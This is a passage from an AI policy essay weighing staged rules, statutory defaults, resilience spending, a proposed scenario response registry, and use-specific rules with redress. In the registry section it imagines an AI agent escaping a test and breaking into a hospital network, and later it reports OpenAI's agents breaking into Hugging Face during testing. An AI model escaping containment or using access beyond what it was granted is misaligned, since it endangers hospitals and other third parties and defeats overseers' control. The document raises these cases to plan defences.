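Most requirements that need stages also need a fixed minimum, which limits the damage if the trigger is late. Suppose a stronger minimum adds half a unit to the staged rule's loss in each of the slow and steady futures, but cuts its loss from a late trigger from 32 to 24. If all three futures get equal weight, the staged rule is now better than the middle rule as long as the trigger is late less than three times in eight, up from one in four before. The benefit depends on how much loss the minimum adds in the slow and steady futures. If it added a whole unit in each, the limit would go back to one in four.

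A default determines what happens if officials fail to decide. In 1984 Congress added what EPA (2016) calls "hammer" provisions to US hazardous waste law. These are requirements that take effect by statute if the agency fails to issue its own rules by a certain date. Under one of them, if the agency had no standards ready by 31 March 1986 for businesses that produce small amounts of hazardous waste, those businesses would have to follow requirements that Congress had already written, including keeping records to track the waste and disposing of it at approved sites.

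A default like this can determine whether staging is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the chance that the signal, the response and the officials all worked was 73%, just short of the 75% that the staged rule needed. If a default raises the chance that the officials do their part from 90% to 99%, the chance that all three work rises to 80%.

The default, which applies if nobody makes a decision, should lead to the less harmful error. For strong cyber models, this means that the stricter stage begins and no safeguard lapses. For hiring software, the existing rule can continue. The default also has to be tolerable, because it may happen. A legislature that threatens to ban all new models if a regulator misses a deadline will probably extend the deadline, and companies will know that.

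### The case for resilience

Even a good mixed rule will sometimes fail. Mengesha argues that prevention with 99% reliability is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system. If safeguards have an independent 99% chance of holding in each of 100 dangerous situations, the chance that they hold in all 100 is only 37%.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents". The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. Jackson argues that preparing for accidents makes economic sense because a country keeps only the benefits of AI that remain after its losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents.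 A second country starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 15 a year. By the end of the seventh year, the second country has gained more in total.

Arvind Narayanan, who defends the "normal technology" view, and two colleagues make resilience central to their approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, in which making the models themselves safe is only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

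Kapoor and Narayanan set out the reasoning in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Limits on who may have powerful models depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that relied on restrictions would therefore have to keep extending them, perhaps to open models and even to publishing research. If a breakthrough then made powerful models cheap to train, society would have few other defences.

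They would rather strengthen what attackers target. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators would get AI tools to search for weaknesses in their own systems, and governments would pay people who report flaws, including flaws in products that don't come from tech companies. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully to guard against biological attacks. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, so they are useful however AI capabilities develop.

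Their main precedent is software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained a lot from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The precedent is encouraging but weaker than it was in May, since models can now break into a hardened network without human help. Learning about a flaw on the same day as the attacker also does little for a hospital that takes six months to install the patch.

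Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run by giving defenders time. Staged rules therefore work well alongside efforts to build resilience. If a cyber rule delays wide access to a model by four months, the delay helps most when someone spends those months repairing hospital systems.

They blame the neglect of resilience on politics. Resilience requires many agencies, legislators and local bodies to cooperate and find money, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. Mengesha also blames economics, because resilience benefits everyone a little while only a few pay for it.

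"Resilience" has a broader meaning here than in the planning literature, where it usually means quick recovery. It includes screening DNA orders, which a planner would call prevention because it stops an attack. Many of the paper's recommendations are therefore useful even against irreparable harm.

### A registry of response plans

Mengesha wants organisations to plan their responses before an emergency. Company safety policies specify when a developer must strengthen its safeguards, but give little guidance on what others should do if those safeguards fail. Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority.

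An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Sensitive plans could stay confidential.

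Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer plans to ask its cloud provider to cut off the agent within an hour, but the provider plans to wait a day for its lawyers. The hospital plans to switch to a backup that runs on the same cloud account the agent has stolen access to. Each plan might look sensible by itself, but together they leave the agent running for a day and then shut down the hospital's backup. The registry could discover this during an exercise.

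Companies have reasons not to take part, since a specific plan limits their freedom to decide later and may reveal weaknesses to competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they did not act when their own trigger was met.

The bond creates new problems. A company that can lose money only after its declared trigger is met will want to declare a very high one, so the panel should cap the trigger. The bond also has to be larger than the cost of shutting down. If a week's shutdown would cost the company $200 million and the bond is $50 million, the company saves money by losing the bond. Lighter regulation is a risky reward too, because a company might write an excellent emergency plan and spend less on prevention.

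Mengesha acknowledges other ways the registry could fail. Organisations might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, though unannounced drills would expose some of these. They might also mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Companies might influence the panel to leave out awkward scenarios.

The registry is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would improve a response. But a first version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. A country could begin with cyberattacks on hospitals, where the participants already know one another and can test much of the plan without waiting for a disaster.

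### Harm that nobody can repair

An obvious objection is that recovery cannot undo some harms, such as the death of a patient while a hospital's computers are down. Preparation can also become an excuse for weak prevention. The Institute for Law & AI notes that sceptics of using insurance to regulate AI raise a version of this problem called moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

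Suppose prevention fails with probability *f*, and preparation removes a share *r* of the resulting harm. Preparation reduces expected harm as long as the complacency it causes does not raise the chance of failure above *f*/(1 − *r*). If *f* is 10% and preparation removes 60% of the harm, the chance of failure could rise to 25% before the benefit disappeared. If preparation removes only 5% of the harm, a rise to about 10.5% cancels the benefit.

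A legislature should therefore never accept weaker safeguards in exchange for a recovery plan where most of the harm would be permanent. Some exchange of this kind may be reasonable for hiring software or brief service outages. Developers should also help pay for the recovery, so that they do not save money on safeguards while hospitals bear the cost.

Still, the objection does not justify leaving out preparation, because no trigger is certain to work and a response can limit even irreversible harm. The first deaths in a pandemic are permanent, but a fast response can prevent many others. Mengesha does not propose replacing prevention, and accepts that it remains the better investment against risks to human survival. Only prevention helps against a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to respond.

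### Rules for particular uses, with redress

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects that most AI regulation uses methods designed for ordinary risk, not uncertainty. Generative AI keeps adapting and interacts with people in ways nobody fully understands, so Howell argues that general rules of this kind cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell therefore prefers rules for particular uses, along with ways to compensate people for harm, possibly through insurance.

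This is appealing partly because it avoids the harm of excessive general rules. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) argues that companies usually invest too little in innovation already, and that overly strict AI regulation makes this worse and reduces experimentation.

The approach suits hiring software well because regulators know what a hiring decision involves and an applicant can point to a particular rejection. Under a good rule, applicants would learn when software had rejected them and could ask a person to reconsider, and the employer or developer would have to pay for proven discrimination. Each complaint would add to the evidence for the next review.

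Rules for each use work less well for dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had put the unreleased model to a particular use. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them for anything. Such rules would come too late in both cases, so the developer needs general duties as well.

Compensation has a limit too, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, the victims get at most a tenth of their losses, and the developer has too little reason to prevent the rest. Insurance could help, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back from AI. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* explains that AI damage is hard to price, and proposes state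 support modelled on US insurance for nuclear power. That would pay more victims, but taxpayers would take over much of the risk unless developers' premiums depended on their safeguards.

A regulator can sometimes recognise a dangerous ability without knowing how people will misuse it, although Howell is right that no rule can list every harm in advance. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers should address AI's future risks now even though these are hard to quantify. A law can follow both Howell and Tokson by giving rejected applicants a right to redress and requiring developers of strong cyber models to restrict access before anyone is hurt.
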